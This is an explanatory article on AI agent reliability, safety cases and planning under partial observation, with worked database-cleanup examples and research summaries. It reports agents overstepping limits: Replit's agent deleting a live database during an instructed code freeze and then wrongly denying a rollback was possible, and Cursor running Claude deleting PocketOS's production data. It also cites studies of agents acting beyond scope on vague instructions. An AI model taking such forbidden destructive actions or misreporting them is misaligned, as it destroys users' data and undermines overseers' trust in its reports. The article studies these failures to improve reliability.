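# Reliability guarantees for AI agents under partial observation, and what safety cases require

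## What separates a reliable agent from a capable one?

An AI agent is an AI system that takes a sequence of actions, through software tools or in the physical world, to carry out a request. Unlike a chatbot, which returns text, an agent can edit files, run commands and change databases. This makes agents more useful but their mistakes more serious, so people who deploy them want to know how dependably they work. Engineers have asked the same question about aircraft, reactors and cars for decades, and much of the vocabulary for discussing reliability comes from that work.

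One of the best-known agent failures happened in July 2025, when Replit's agent deleted the live database of Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, who was testing it. Replit is a platform where people build software by describing it in ordinary language. Fortune (2025) reported that the deletion wiped out data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies during a "code and action freeze", when nothing in the live system should have changed. Lemkin had repeated the prohibition many times, including eleven times in capital letters by SaaStr's count. Afterwards the agent's replies wrongly ruled out a rollback, meaning a return to an earlier saved version, but Lemkin recovered the data by hand.

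Most of this account comes from Lemkin, but Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had deleted data from the production database (the one behind the live service). He wrote that this was "Unacceptable and should never be possible".

The cause is less certain. When Lemkin asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had panicked at empty query results. Both accounts include this explanation, but what a language model says about its own motives is weak evidence of what caused its output. The set-up around the agent is better documented. Development work and the live app shared a single database, which SaaStr admits it had not realised. The agent also had no access to Replit's documentation on backups, which Masad acknowledged too, according to TechTarget.

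### Capability and reliability

None of this makes the agent incapable. Lemkin had spent more than 100 hours over nine days building an app with it. Capability is what an agent can achieve in at least some runs under favourable conditions. Reliability is the probability that it works without failure over a stated period or number of requests, under stated conditions. One good run is enough to establish capability, but it is almost no evidence of reliability.

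Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, list the Replit deletion alongside an unauthorised purchase by OpenAI's Operator agent and illegal business advice from a New York City chatbot. They report that internal assessments had rated each system as capable. They argue that a highly capable system can be unreliable, while a less capable one can be highly reliable within the conditions that suit it. A script that deletes only the tables on a list signed by a person has very limited capabilities, but it may run for years without a mistake.

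The claim that reliability is independent of capability seems a little strong. An agent that cannot do a task at all will fail at it every time, and a better model may well fail less often. Reliability still has to be measured separately, though, because we cannot infer it from capability.

The usual benchmark score, an average success rate over many tasks, is not enough to show that an agent is reliable. As Rabanser and colleagues point out, an average cannot distinguish an agent that always fails on the same tasks from one that fails at random at the same rate. Only users of the first can learn which tasks to send elsewhere. The average also counts a formatting slip the same as a deleted file. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) classes average benchmark accuracy as a measure of capability only. An average is still relevant to reliability because it is a frequency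 of success, but nothing in it ties that frequency to a particular use.

People who run agents already trade capability for reliability. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, interviewed 20 teams and surveyed practitioners behind 86 deployed systems between April and November 2025. Reliability was the top development challenge, and 68% of the systems ran at most ten steps before a person intervened. The teams deliberately gave up capability to keep control. The sample leans towards the researchers' own professional networks and the models are now a year old, so the percentages are less trustworthy than the teams' reasons for limiting their agents.

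### What a reliability claim has to fix

Pan, Hong and Xie consider a reliability claim valid only if it comes with a definition of failure, an operating envelope and documented evidence. If somebody had claimed in June 2025 that Replit's agent was 99% reliable, the claim would not have met this standard if any of the three were missing.

Whether the July episode counts against the claim depends on the definition of failure. It does not count if failure means permanent loss of data, because Lemkin got his data back. If failure means any breach of an instruction, the agent had already failed, since SaaStr complains of repeated unauthorised code changes during the freeze. The false statement about rollback is a failure only under some definitions. Pan, Hong and Xie want the definition to cover wrong results and also unacceptable processes, such as unauthorised actions, privacy breaches and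 unsafe use of tools. They would also credit an agent that stops and hands an unclear case to a person, whereas a plain success rate would count the unfinished task against it.

The operating envelope is the stated range of users, requests, tools and conditions that a reliability claim covers. To interpret the 99% figure, we need to know whether its envelope includes a customer who is not a developer, a freeze that the platform cannot enforce, or a development tool with access to live data. If the figure came from practice projects with throwaway data, the deletion does not contradict it, because the deletion happened outside the envelope. Someone can always defend a claim by narrowing its envelope, but the claim then covers less of what people do with the agent.

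Finally, evidence consists of tests before release, monitoring afterwards and analysis of incidents. It holds only while conditions stay materially the same, and a change to the model, prompt, permissions or tools can invalidate it. For example, Replit's documentation now describes a fix that gives each app a separate development database, so that changes made while building the app do not directly modify live data. Failure counts from the old setup are therefore poor evidence of how reliable or unreliable the new one is.

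A worked example from the same research covers self-driving cars on California's public roads between December 2017 and November 2019. It explicitly defines failure as a disengagement, meaning an exit from autonomous mode, rather than a crash. The data are the disengagements and mileage that manufacturers had to report. Waymo logged 224 disengagements and Zoox 58, so Waymo looks about four times worse by raw count. Per 1,000 miles, Waymo had 0.083 disengagements and Zoox had 0.593, so Zoox looks about seven times worse. The definition of failure matters as much as the mileage, because a car that does something dangerous without anyone taking over adds nothing to the count.

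Pan, Hong and Xie know of no comparable field record for agents. The evidence is mostly reports of individual incidents. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that on 24 April 2026 the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, used a single call to the cloud provider Railway to delete the production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»*, reported another deletion that July, in which Claude Opus 5 mistook a live environment for a test one. These cases show that capable agents can destroy live data, but they can't be used to calculate a rate, because none of the reports includes a count of the times agents worked on live databases without incident.

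An agent's reliability depends on the model together with its tools, its permissions and the people watching it, so a claim about the model alone is incomplete. According to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)*, PocketOS founder Jer Crane emphasized the surrounding systems more than the model: one call could wipe a storage volume and its backups, with no confirmation step. Writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab concedes that the call took effect immediately and offered no undo, but adds that Railway later recovered all the data.

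### Hidden facts, changing conditions and the safety case

An agent acts under partial observation when it sees only part of what determines the result of its actions. The facts that affect the outcome but that it does not see directly are the hidden state. At PocketOS, the agent had a working access token and the identifier of a storage volume, but it could not tell from either that a business depended on the volume. At most, such an agent can assign a probability to each possible hidden state, and theorists call these probabilities its belief state. Humans are also in this position more often than they notice. SaaStr, for example, did not know that its two databases were one. But missing information does not excuse every failure. Replit's agent had the freeze instruction, and obeying it would have been safe whichever database the agent was connected to.

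Deployment variation means that the conditions an agent meets in use differ from those in testing and change over time. Railway's dashboard gave users 48 hours to undo the deletion of a volume, but its API deleted volumes immediately until the company changed it in response to the incident. Anyone who had tested deletion only in the dashboard would have wrongly expected the agent's deletion through the API to be reversible. Upgrading a model can also disrupt a working system, and some of the teams that Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues interviewed kept old models running because newer ones broke their agents.

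A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. It starts from a claim, for instance that an agent will delete live data in a particular company's databases less than once in 10,000 requests. The evidence might be a log of test runs. The argument must explain why the evidence supports the claim, and in particular why results from test databases should carry over to live ones. Other types of claim, such as that the agent cannot reach live data at all, need different evidence. Pan, Hong and Xie propose a similar document, the "reliability case", and advise engineers to write it before they give a system more autonomy. The two are not interchangeable, because an agent can do a harmful thing very reliably, and an agent that does nothing is safe even though it never completes its task.

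### An agent that clears out unused tables

In an invented example, a company's databases have filled up with tables, which are sets of records such as customers or invoices. Some tables serve running software, and others are left over from projects that ended years ago. The company assigns an agent to clear them out. Each request names one table, and the agent deletes it, keeps it or refers it to a person.

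One table in ten is live, meaning that something still uses it, and the rest are abandoned. The agent cannot see which tables are live, but it can run a status check that looks for signs of use. The check correctly identifies 95% of live tables and 95% of abandoned ones. It might miss a live table in June if only the year-end accounts use it, or mistake an abandoned table for a live one because a forgotten backup job still accesses it.

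Deleting a live table is a far more serious failure than keeping an abandoned one or referring a table to a person. Those are still worth avoiding, because the first wastes some storage and the second takes a few minutes of the person's time.

Now take 1,000 requests, with 100 live tables and 900 abandoned ones among them, and three ways of building the agent:

| How the agent acts | Abandoned tables deleted | Live tables deleted |
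|---|---|---|
| Deletes every table | 900 | 100 |
| Deletes when the check reads "abandoned", otherwise keeps | 855 on average | 5 on average |
| Refers every table to a person | 0 | 0 |

An agent that refers every task to somebody else never commits the failure, but it does no useful work either. It would rank first under a claim that covered only failures, so a company also has to state how much useful work it expects from the agent.

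In a demonstration on one abandoned table, the other two agents would both normally delete it, and a spectator would call both capable. In use, the agent that deletes everything fails on one request in ten, and the agent that follows the check fails on one in 200. Reliability is how often an agent fails and under which conditions, so even the second figure applies only to this check and this mix of tables. If the company used the same agent on a newer database where half the tables were live, it would delete 25 live tables per 1,000 requests instead of 5. Its capability would be unchanged, because capability is only whether the agent can succeed.

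## How does missing information change what an agent does?

In 1,000 requests, the status check returns "abandoned" for about 860 tables, and five of those are live. The agent cannot see anything that distinguishes these five from the rest, and a more capable agent with the same reading would do no better. The agent can still delete the table, check again or ask somebody. To compare these options, we need a model of how an agent should act when it cannot see all the relevant facts.

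### The model and the belief state

A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is the standard mathematical model of acting on incomplete observations. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, took it from operations research and set out how an AI agent could use it. The model has six parts:

| Part | What it specifies | In the example |
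|---|---|---|
| States | The ways the world could be | The table is live, abandoned or already deleted |
| Actions | What the agent can do | Run the check, delete, keep, refer |
| Transition probabilities | How likely each next state is, given the current state and the action | The check changes nothing, while deletion removes the table |
| Rewards | How good or bad each action is in each state | A heavy loss for deleting a live table, a small one for wasted storage |
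| Observations | What the agent can see | "In use" or "abandoned" |
| Observation probabilities | How likely each observation is, given the action and the state that results | The check is right 95% of the time |

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and the action, and not on anything earlier. Because the agent never sees the state itself, it works from its belief state. After taking action a and observing o, it replaces its old belief b with a new one, b′:

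b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) × Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) ÷ Pr(o | a, b)

The sum uses the transition probabilities T to update the old belief for whatever the action may have changed. Multiplying by the observation probability O then gives more weight to states that make the observation likely. Dividing by Pr(o | a, b), the overall probability of the observation, makes the new probabilities add up to one.

A status check does not alter the table, so the update here reduces to ordinary Bayes' rule. Before any check, the probability that the table is live is 10%. A live table gives an "abandoned" reading 5% of the time, so the probability that the table is live and gives that reading is 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.005. The probability that the table is abandoned and gives that reading is 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.855. After an "abandoned" reading, the probability that the table is live is therefore 0.005 ÷ (0.005 + 0.855), or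 0.58%. A second, independent "abandoned" reading lowers it to 0.03%. An "in use" reading is much less conclusive. It leaves a 32% chance that the table is abandoned, because abandoned tables are nine times as common as live ones.

If the agent deletes after a single "abandoned" reading, it destroys a live table in 0.5% of requests. This is slightly below 0.58% because some requests never produce that reading. Requiring two readings cuts the rate to 0.025%, or one request in 4,000, but the agent then deletes about 812 of the 900 abandoned tables instead of 855.

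This improvement depends on the two checks being independent. If both read the same out-of-date record, the failure rate stays at 0.5%. Partial overlap in what the checks miss also raises the rate considerably. Suppose half of the missed live tables are used only for the year-end accounts, so every check run in June misses them. Two June checks then leave a failure rate of about 0.26%, ten times the rate for independent checks.

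### Why the latest observation is not enough

Kaelbling and colleagues explain that a correctly computed belief state is a sufficient statistic for the agent's history, meaning that more detail about past actions and observations would add no information about the current state. The agent can therefore choose the best action from its belief state alone and forget the history. However, this result assumes a correct model. If the check is right 80% of the time but the agent assumes 95%, the agent will compute the wrong beliefs and act on them with too much confidence.

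Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, points out that these classical results show a belief state is enough for optimal action, not that a good agent needs one. Still, throwing away the history can hurt. Kaelbling and colleagues describe a robot in an office building that maps its latest observation straight to an action, so it must do the same thing in every corridor that looks the same, even when the right direction differs. This is aliasing, meaning that the agent treats two situations as the same although they call for different actions.

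Suppose the database check reads "in use" for a table on Monday and "abandoned" on Tuesday. The two readings cancel out, and the chance that the table is live returns to 10%. An agent that looks only at Tuesday's reading treats the table as if that chance were 0.58%, and deletes it. If the agent also reran the check whenever it read "in use", and the errors were independent, it would delete every live table, because each would eventually produce a false "abandoned".

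Remembering only the most likely state is not enough either. Before any check, the most likely state is "abandoned", with 90% probability. An agent that kept only that conclusion would have no reason to run the check.

### A floor on failure

Suppose the agent gets one check and cannot refer a table to anyone. If every correct decision counts equally, its best policy is to delete the table when the check returns "abandoned" and keep it when the check returns "in use". It is then right in 95% of requests. It deletes a live table in 0.5% of requests and keeps an abandoned one in 4.5%.

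Regret measures how far an agent falls short of the best result attainable with the information available. Nayebi defines normalised regret as δ = 1 − V/V\*, where V is the agent's probability of success and V\* is the best attainable. Rearranging this gives the probability of failure:

failure probability = 1 − (1 − δ)V\*

An agent with zero regret still fails on a request with probability 1 − V\*, which is 5% here.

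Low regret is also weak evidence about which failures occur. An agent that deletes every table is right 90% of the time, so its normalised regret is only 5.3%, yet it destroys 20 times as many live tables as the best policy does. Better information can even lead to more of the harmful errors if the score treats all errors alike. With two independent checks, the most accurate policy is right 98.8% of the time. It deletes tables whose readings conflict, because nine in ten of them are abandoned. As a result, it destroys a live table in 0.98% of requests, nearly double the rate with one check. The policy's inference is sound, but the score doesn't treat losing a live table as worse than wasting some storage.

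Agents that rely on old notes face the same limit. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) compares a case in which a critical fact has changed with one in which it has not. Before the first check, both cases look identical to the agent, so any policy that uses only the available information must act the same way in both. Scoring the agent against the hidden truth would therefore mix bad decisions with uncertainty that no decision could have removed. Separating the two does not make the agent safe, but it lets an engineer determine whether to improve the agent or the information it receives.

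Three changes can lower the floor. A better observation, such as a log covering the whole year, lets the agent distinguish tables that previously looked the same. A reversible action doesn't make the guess more certain, but it reduces the harm if the guess is wrong. For instance, the agent could disable a table for a month before deleting it, although this would not protect a table that nobody needs until December. A referral passes the decision to a person, who may know the answer but will also make some mistakes. A shield, a component outside the agent that blocks any action not shown to be safe, also cannot identify the five live tables if it sees only the same reading.

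### What a careful agent does

To choose between these options, the agent has to weigh probabilities against costs. Suppose that losing a live table costs the company $10,000, leaving an abandoned one in place costs $10, and a referral takes $5 of somebody's time. After one "abandoned" reading, deletion has an expected cost of $58, so the agent should not delete yet, even though the table is almost certainly abandoned. If the agent instead runs a second independent check, deletes when the readings agree and refers when they conflict, the expected cost is about $3.20 before counting the check itself. That is about $1.80 less than referring immediately, so the check is worth running if it costs less than that. If losing a live table cost only $100, the agent should delete after the same single reading, so its caution should depend on the stakes.

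Kaelbling and colleagues use the tiger problem to show the value of gathering information before acting. An agent stands before two closed doors, one with a tiger behind it and the other with a reward. Opening the door with the reward earns 10 points, and opening the one with the tiger loses 100. The agent can also listen for the tiger, which loses 1 point and indicates the correct door 85% of the time. Opening a door at random loses 45 points on average. When the problem repeats indefinitely, the best policy is to keep listening until the agent has heard the tiger behind one door two more times than behind the other. If listening is right only 65% of the time, the difference has to be five. An agent with less reliable information should therefore gather more of it before doing something it cannot undo.

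It also has to remember what it learned and when, because facts change. *ERRAND* (2026), a method for keeping an agent's notes current, models this with a formula for q, the probability that a recorded fact no longer holds:

q(t + Δ) = q∞ + (q(t) − q∞)e^(−κΔ)

If the agent makes no new observation for a time Δ, q drifts towards a long-run value q∞, at a speed κ that depends on how often the fact changes. Suppose abandoned tables come back into use at a rate of 1% a month, and live ones fall out of use at 9% a month. Two independent "abandoned" readings leave a 0.03% chance that the table is live, but after a month without further checks that chance rises to about 1%, which is more than a single fresh reading would leave.

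In the model, asking a person a question is an action like any other, with a drawback and an uncertain result. According to *LHAW* (2026), a benchmark of long tasks with information removed from the instructions, an agent should ask only when the answer is worth more than the interruption. The agent may also be able to find a missing fact itself, for example by listing a folder's contents. *Asking What Matters* (2026) adds that the person has to be able to answer. A new employee may not know whether the year-end accounts use a particular table. If neither checking nor asking reduces the risk enough, the agent should leave the table alone and report why.

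### Do language-model agents check and ask?

In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran the experiment closest to the table-clearing example. They built 69 kinds of maintenance task, such as deleting old code branches or expired files, and wrote each instruction in 32 versions. The versions varied in how clearly they stated the action, how precisely they named the target and how far a mistake could spread, while the environment and the correct action stayed the same. Five combinations of model and harness (the software that connects a model to its tools) ran the tasks without asking for confirmation before each action, and scripts recorded what had changed.

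When the instruction named its target exactly, agents did the right thing and nothing more in 67.9% of the runs in which they acted. When the target was vaguest and several objects fitted the description, they did so in 8.6% of the runs in which they acted and changed a wrong object in 75.1%. Agents still acted on 36% to 81% of these vague instructions, depending on the combination. Across all runs, including those without any action, 27% to 46% went beyond the intended target or scope.

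More worryingly, the stakes barely changed the agents' behavior. They acted in 65.5% of runs when the damage would stay contained and in 64.0% when it could spread to shared or production systems. An agent that weighed potential losses as in the $10,000 example would have become much more cautious. The rates are not forecasts of real incidents, because the models were fairly small, including Claude Haiku 4.5, and many companies would require confirmation for such actions. But requiring confirmation would only move the decision to a person, and would not make the agents themselves more cautious when the stakes are higher.

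Missing rules are harder to notice than missing targets. An agent that finds three old branches can ask which one to delete, but it may have no reason to ask about a restriction that nobody mentioned. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 48 tasks. Each had a complete version and six others that left the goal, the context or the constraints ambiguous or missing. Five models in four harnesses produced 20,160 runs. A run succeeded only if the agent finished the task and respected all the original constraints, including any it had not been told about.

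Agents succeeded in 76.5% of runs when they had complete instructions. When the constraints were left out, they finished the task in 77.5% of runs but succeeded in none, so tracking only task completion would have missed the problem. The zero success rate is partly due to the design, because the scoring held agents to rules they had never received and the tasks included tools that could break those rules.

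The agents seldom asked for the missing information, although asking would have helped. Across the incomplete versions, agents asked a question in about one run in ten with three of the harnesses, and in about one in four with the fourth. Huang and colleagues did not answer the questions, but estimated the effect of answering by substituting results from the same system's runs with complete instructions. Estimated success rose from 12.5% to 36.6% when the goal was missing, but only from zero to 3.2% when the constraints were missing.

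Those estimates assume that an agent gets all the information it lacks when it asks a question. Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *From Questions to Decisions*, collected 79 sessions with 19 people who held facts that an agent needed for planning. After the agent proposed a wrong plan, 43% of the people's replies left out the fact that would have corrected it, compared with only 7% of replies from an ordinary simulated user. Estimates that assume complete answers, and tests with such simulated users, may therefore overstate how effective asking is.

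The main experiment by Tang and colleagues covers 43 tasks, such as planning delivery routes and staff rotas. A person, or a simulated operator modelled on the human sessions, knows facts missing from the records, for instance that one driver must be back by 10:00. A solver works out which facts would change the best plan. Each task also contains similar facts that would not change it, such as a return time for a driver whose route would be the same anyway. A good agent should ask mostly about facts that would change the plan.

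Four leading models showed only a slight preference for facts that changed the plan, uncovering 39–52% of them and 32–41% of the lookalikes. Their first plans were impossible to carry out on 58–98% of tasks, compared with 5–28% when they received every fact at the start. This suggests that the models had more trouble getting the information than using it. The operator answered only questions about specific objects, so asking "Any other constraints?" did not help. A helpful colleague might well answer that question, so the test is harsher than some workplaces.

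The agents could also revise a rejected plan. In a smaller comparison on 22 tasks with a single model, 33–49% of first plans were impossible, but fewer than 8% of final plans were. Revision works for a delivery schedule that nobody has carried out yet, but an agent that has already deleted a live database table may not get a second attempt.

Agents also choose poorly which facts to check when the choice is theirs. Nakayashiki (2026), in *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked*, gave models six notes from earlier work and let them look up the sources of two before making a business decision. One note prohibited an action, but a newer record had withdrawn the prohibition. In the main experiment, models looked up that note's source in about one case in five and followed the outdated prohibition in 77% of cases. When the experimenter used one of the two look-ups on that note, the number of decisions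 that matched the current record rose from 34 to 145 out of 150. The models could use the right information when they had it, but they rarely looked for it.

The scenarios are artificial, and the forced look-up relied on knowing in advance which note mattered. In another experiment, however, Nakayashiki told models to prefer notes that state a limit on an option under consideration. This one-sentence instruction removed most of the errors without identifying the outdated note. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, had less success with prompting. Their models either asked about every request or asked questions too vague to recover the missing fact. The researchers therefore trained the models on both skills together, with separate rewards for when and how to ask. The results are compatible, because Nakayashiki told models what to look for in a short list, whereas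 Li and colleagues needed them to notice that something was absent.

A fact can change after the agent checks it but before the agent acts on it. *EnvOS* (2026) tests this by showing an agent a value in an application, changing the value, and then scoring what the agent commits rather than what it reports. The table-clearing agent can address this by running its last check immediately before deletion.

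### The limits of exact planning

An agent with a complete POMDP could in principle calculate the best action for every belief state, but in practice this quickly becomes too hard. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987), in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes*, showed that the problem with partially observed states is PSPACE-complete, which places it among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory. Researchers generally expect that no fast method can solve all such problems, although fast methods are available when the agent can see the full state. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis also showed that, even after unlimited advance planning, probably no efficient program could carry out an optimal policy step by step.

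Madani, Hanks and Condon (1999) proved in *On the Undecidability of Probabilistic Planning* that when tasks have no fixed end, no algorithm can decide, for every such problem, whether some plan succeeds with more than a given probability. Kaelbling and colleagues note that when later rewards count for steadily less, a planner can still get arbitrarily close to the best value by looking far enough ahead. But this may take impractically long. *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* concludes that, unless some widely held assumptions in complexity theory are false, designers must choose between efficient computation and a guarantee of near-optimal results.

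These results rule out a fast planner that is guaranteed to work on every POMDP, but many individual problems are easy. The table example needs only a few lines of arithmetic, because the belief state before deletion is a single number and the decision ends after a few steps. A company can also settle for less than the best possible policy by adopting a simple rule, such as deleting only after two independent "abandoned" readings, and checking that the rule's failure rate is acceptable.

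For an agent in a real company, the harder problem is usually finding the right numbers to put into the model. The company would have to measure what share of its tables are live, how often its check is wrong, and how often its two checks are wrong together.

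## What must a dependable agent know and remember?

A belief state is enough for an agent to choose the best available action, but an agent might succeed without one. This matters when assessing an agent, because its performance is much easier to observe than its internal workings. Several theorems show that an agent that does well enough on certain tasks must have learned particular facts about its environment or keep particular facts in memory.

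The oldest result is the good regulator theorem, which Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published in 1970. Its slogan is that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. A regulator is anything that keeps a system in a desired condition, as a thermostat does. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) argues that the proof supports much less. It shows that, under several strong assumptions, a regulator that keeps its environment as predictable as possible responds to each state with one fixed action. Calling that list of responses a model is a stretch, because the response may be the same in every state, as with an agent that deletes every table regardless of what the company's databases contain.

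### Working out what an agent knows from its choices

Richens and colleagues prove that any agent that can achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned a world model. They define a world model as a set of estimates of the environment's transition probabilities, each accurate to within a stated error.

In their setting, the agent sees the full state. The environment has finitely many states and fixed transition probabilities, and the agent can get from any state to any other. A goal is a sequence of steps to complete in order, or a choice between several such sequences, and its depth is the number of steps in the longest one. For every goal of depth n or less, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best attainable, so δ is an upper limit on the agent's normalised regret on its worst goal.

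The proof works by making the agent bet. Suppose a database command times out with probability P = 0.1, and an assessor wants to find out whether the agent has learned this. The assessor sets a goal with two ways to succeed. The agent can take action A first, and then it must run the command 50 times with at most k time-outs. Or it can take action B first, and then it needs more than k time-outs. The agent can't influence the number of time-outs, so it does best by picking the likelier outcome, and its first action reveals which one it picked. The assessor repeats this for each k:

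| k | Chance of at most k time-outs | Chance of more than k | Best first action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25% | 75% | B |
| 4 | 43% | 57% | B |
| 5 | 62% | 38% | A |
| 6 | 77% | 23% | A |

An ideal agent switches from B to A at k = 5. Dividing 5 by the 50 attempts gives 0.1, the probability the assessor wanted. A less capable agent may switch too early or too late, but only slightly, because it can choose the less likely outcome only when the two chances are close. With δ = 0.1, the less likely outcome must be at least 90% as likely as the other. At k = 4 it is only 76% as likely, so the agent still has to switch at 5. With δ = 0.3 it could switch at 4, and the assessor would estimate 0.08.

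In general, the error of the estimate P̂ satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) ÷ ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

Each attempt adds two steps to the goal and the opening action adds one, so 50 attempts need a depth of 101. For P = 0.1, n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.045. The error in the example was smaller because the bound has to hold for every such agent and environment.

The bound shrinks as n grows, even for agents that often fail. An agent with δ = 0.9 may succeed only a tenth as often as the best possible agent, but if it does at least that well on goals of depth 901, its choices determine P to within 0.045. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent that plans only one step ahead can act perfectly while its choices reveal nothing about the probabilities, since it only has to know which action is most likely to work. Passing a test of single-step tasks is therefore poor evidence that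 an agent understands its environment.

The error bound is weak for rare events, which matter most for dependability. If the command corrupts a table once in 1,000 runs, the bound at depth 101 is about 0.005, nearly five times the probability itself. An agent that assumed corruption never happens could still meet the performance requirement. To guarantee an error of at most half the true probability, the agent would have to handle goals of depth about 8,900.

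Richens and colleagues also tested the method on agents that break the theorem's assumptions, trained in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely on some goals, so the theorem gave no guarantee about what could be learned from its choices. A simplified version of the method still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the depth n of the goals the agents mastered increased. This suggests that good average performance may be enough for the method to work, at least in a small environment.

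### Random choices and hidden states

The original proof assumes that the agent sees the full state and always makes the same choice in the same situation. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions. They are related because random choices can help an agent that cannot see where it is. For example, an agent might be unable to tell two rooms apart when it has to turn left in the first and right in the second. It never gets out if it always makes the same turn, but it eventually does if it turns at random.

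Randomness makes an agent's choices less informative. An agent that flips a coin between "at most k" and "more than k" always has at least half the best attainable chance of success, and it reveals nothing. The theorem therefore requires δ < ½. The assessor now looks for the point at which the agent starts to favour "at most k" more often than not. With N attempts, the error is at most

√(2P(1 − P)L ÷ N) + 2L ÷ 3N + 1 ÷ N, where L = ln(2(1 − δ) ÷ (1 − 2δ))

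For P = 0.1, 50 attempts and δ = 0.1, this is about 0.085, nearly double the earlier bound.

Cifuentes then proves that the same bound holds under partial observation, on these conditions:

- The environment has finitely many states and actions, its transition probabilities are fixed, and every state can be reached from every other.
- From every starting state, the agent has at least 1 − δ times the best attainable chance of success on goals up to depth 2N + 1, with δ < ½.
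- The goals refer to the true states, although the agent sees only observations.
- The agent pays no penalty for taking a long time.

The agent's choices reveal the transition probabilities however uninformative its observations are, even if every state looks the same. Cifuentes calls this counterintuitive and explains it by how little the goals demand. After the agent places its bet, moving at random is as good as any other strategy, because a random walk eventually makes the required number of attempts. The agent doesn't need to know where it is, and it may achieve the goal without knowing that it has.

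The theorem concerns the rules of the environment, such as how often abandoned tables come back into use. It does not show that the agent knows whether a given table is live. An agent could know that rate exactly and still delete all five live tables that the status check misses in 1,000 requests.

Cifuentes also points out that the theorem can fail if the goals refer to observations instead of true states. When all states look alike, the best policy for such goals does not depend on the transition probabilities, so nobody can recover those probabilities from the policy. The theorem might also fail if there is a penalty for delay, because moving at random would no longer be the best strategy.

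Nayebi argues that low regret under partial observation does not generally reveal the environment's transition probabilities. This is compatible with the theorem because the two results use different goals. Nayebi's bets pay out on what the agent will observe, and two different hidden environments can produce the same observations. Which result applies depends on what the assessor can see. Goals can refer to which tables are actually live in a test database where the assessor planted them, but in a customer's database, where nobody knows this for certain, they can refer only to what somebody later observes.

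Cifuentes shows that the bets can be simpler for agents that don't choose at random. Goals with just two alternatives are enough, such as a time-out on the next run or s successful runs in a row. With P = 0.1, an ideal agent prefers 21 successful runs (10.9%) to one time-out (10%), but prefers the time-out to 22 successful runs (9.8%). From those two choices alone, we can infer that P is between about 0.099 and 0.103.

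### Average scores and the size of a belief

It is hard to prove a limit on regret for every goal, and benchmarks usually report averages. Nayebi therefore assumes only that average regret is low, and allows for an agent that chooses at random.

The argument starts from the cost of a bad bet. Suppose one outcome has probability ½ + m and the other ½ − m, where m is the margin. An agent that bets on the less likely outcome gives up 2m of the ½ + m it could have had, so its normalised regret is 4m/(1 + 2m). If it does this only some of the time, its regret is smaller in proportion. A bad bet with a margin of at least γ therefore costs at least

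c(γ) = 4γ/(1 + 2γ)

When γ = 0.4, the more likely outcome has a probability of at least 90%, and c(γ) is 0.889. If an agent's average regret is 1%, at most 1.1% of all its bets can be bad bets on questions this clear. On questions close to a coin flip, regret is weak evidence of what the agent knows, because a bad bet adds almost no regret.

When the agent sees the full state, this is enough to approximately recover the transition probabilities, but the guarantee is weaker than the worst-case one. With 50 attempts, an average regret of 1%, and transition probabilities of 0.1, the average error is at most about 0.13, plus a term that shrinks as the number of attempts grows.

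When part of the state is hidden, Nayebi looks instead at the agent's predictions of what it will observe after a given series of actions. The agent's choices on single bets are not enough to recover these predictions. The proof uses two environments that differ in how likely a fact, hidden from the agent at the start, is to be true. For example, the probability might be 0.6 in one and 0.9 in the other. An ideal agent bets that the fact is true in both environments, and it also chooses the same way in both on every other bet about the future, so its choices never reveal which probability it has learned.

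The table-clearing agent shows why this is a problem. The probability that a table is live is 10% before any check, 0.58% after one "abandoned" reading and 0.03% after two independent ones. If asked to bet on whether the table is live, the agent should bet against it in all three situations, so it could bet perfectly without being able to tell them apart. But with the costs in the earlier example, it should delete the table only after two independent "abandoned" readings.

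Bets at several thresholds solve this. The assessor offers the agent a choice between a bet that pays if the table is live and a lottery that pays with a known probability λ. An agent that puts the chance at 10% takes the bet when λ is 5% and the lottery when λ is 15%. With ten lotteries at 5%, 15% and so on up to 95%, it takes the bet once in ten choices, and that fraction is the assessor's estimate of its belief. For K evenly spaced lotteries and an average regret of δ̄, Nayebi proves that the average squared error of these estimates is at most

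2δ̄ + 1/(4K²)

With one lottery and no regret, the assessor learns only whether the probability is above or below one half, and the error can be as large as 0.5. With ten lotteries and no regret, the error is at most 0.05. But if average regret is 1%, the typical error with ten lotteries can reach 0.15.

This is too coarse for the decision to delete, which depends on fractions of a percent. An assessor can do better by setting the lottery's chance of winning at the point where the decision changes. At the earlier costs of $10,000 for a lost live table and $5 for a referral, deletion is cheaper than referral only when the chance that the table is live is below 0.05%, so the lottery should have a 0.05% chance of winning. After one "abandoned" reading the agent should take the bet, and after two it should take the lottery.

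### What the agent has to remember

Nayebi applies the same reasoning to memory. Two histories might both end with an "abandoned" reading. In the first, the agent saw in January that the year-end accounts used the table. In the second, it saw that the table belonged to a project that had closed. If the table is at least 90% likely to be live after the first history and at most 10% likely after the second, then γ = 0.4. An agent that remembers only the latest reading aliases the two histories and must bet the same way after both.

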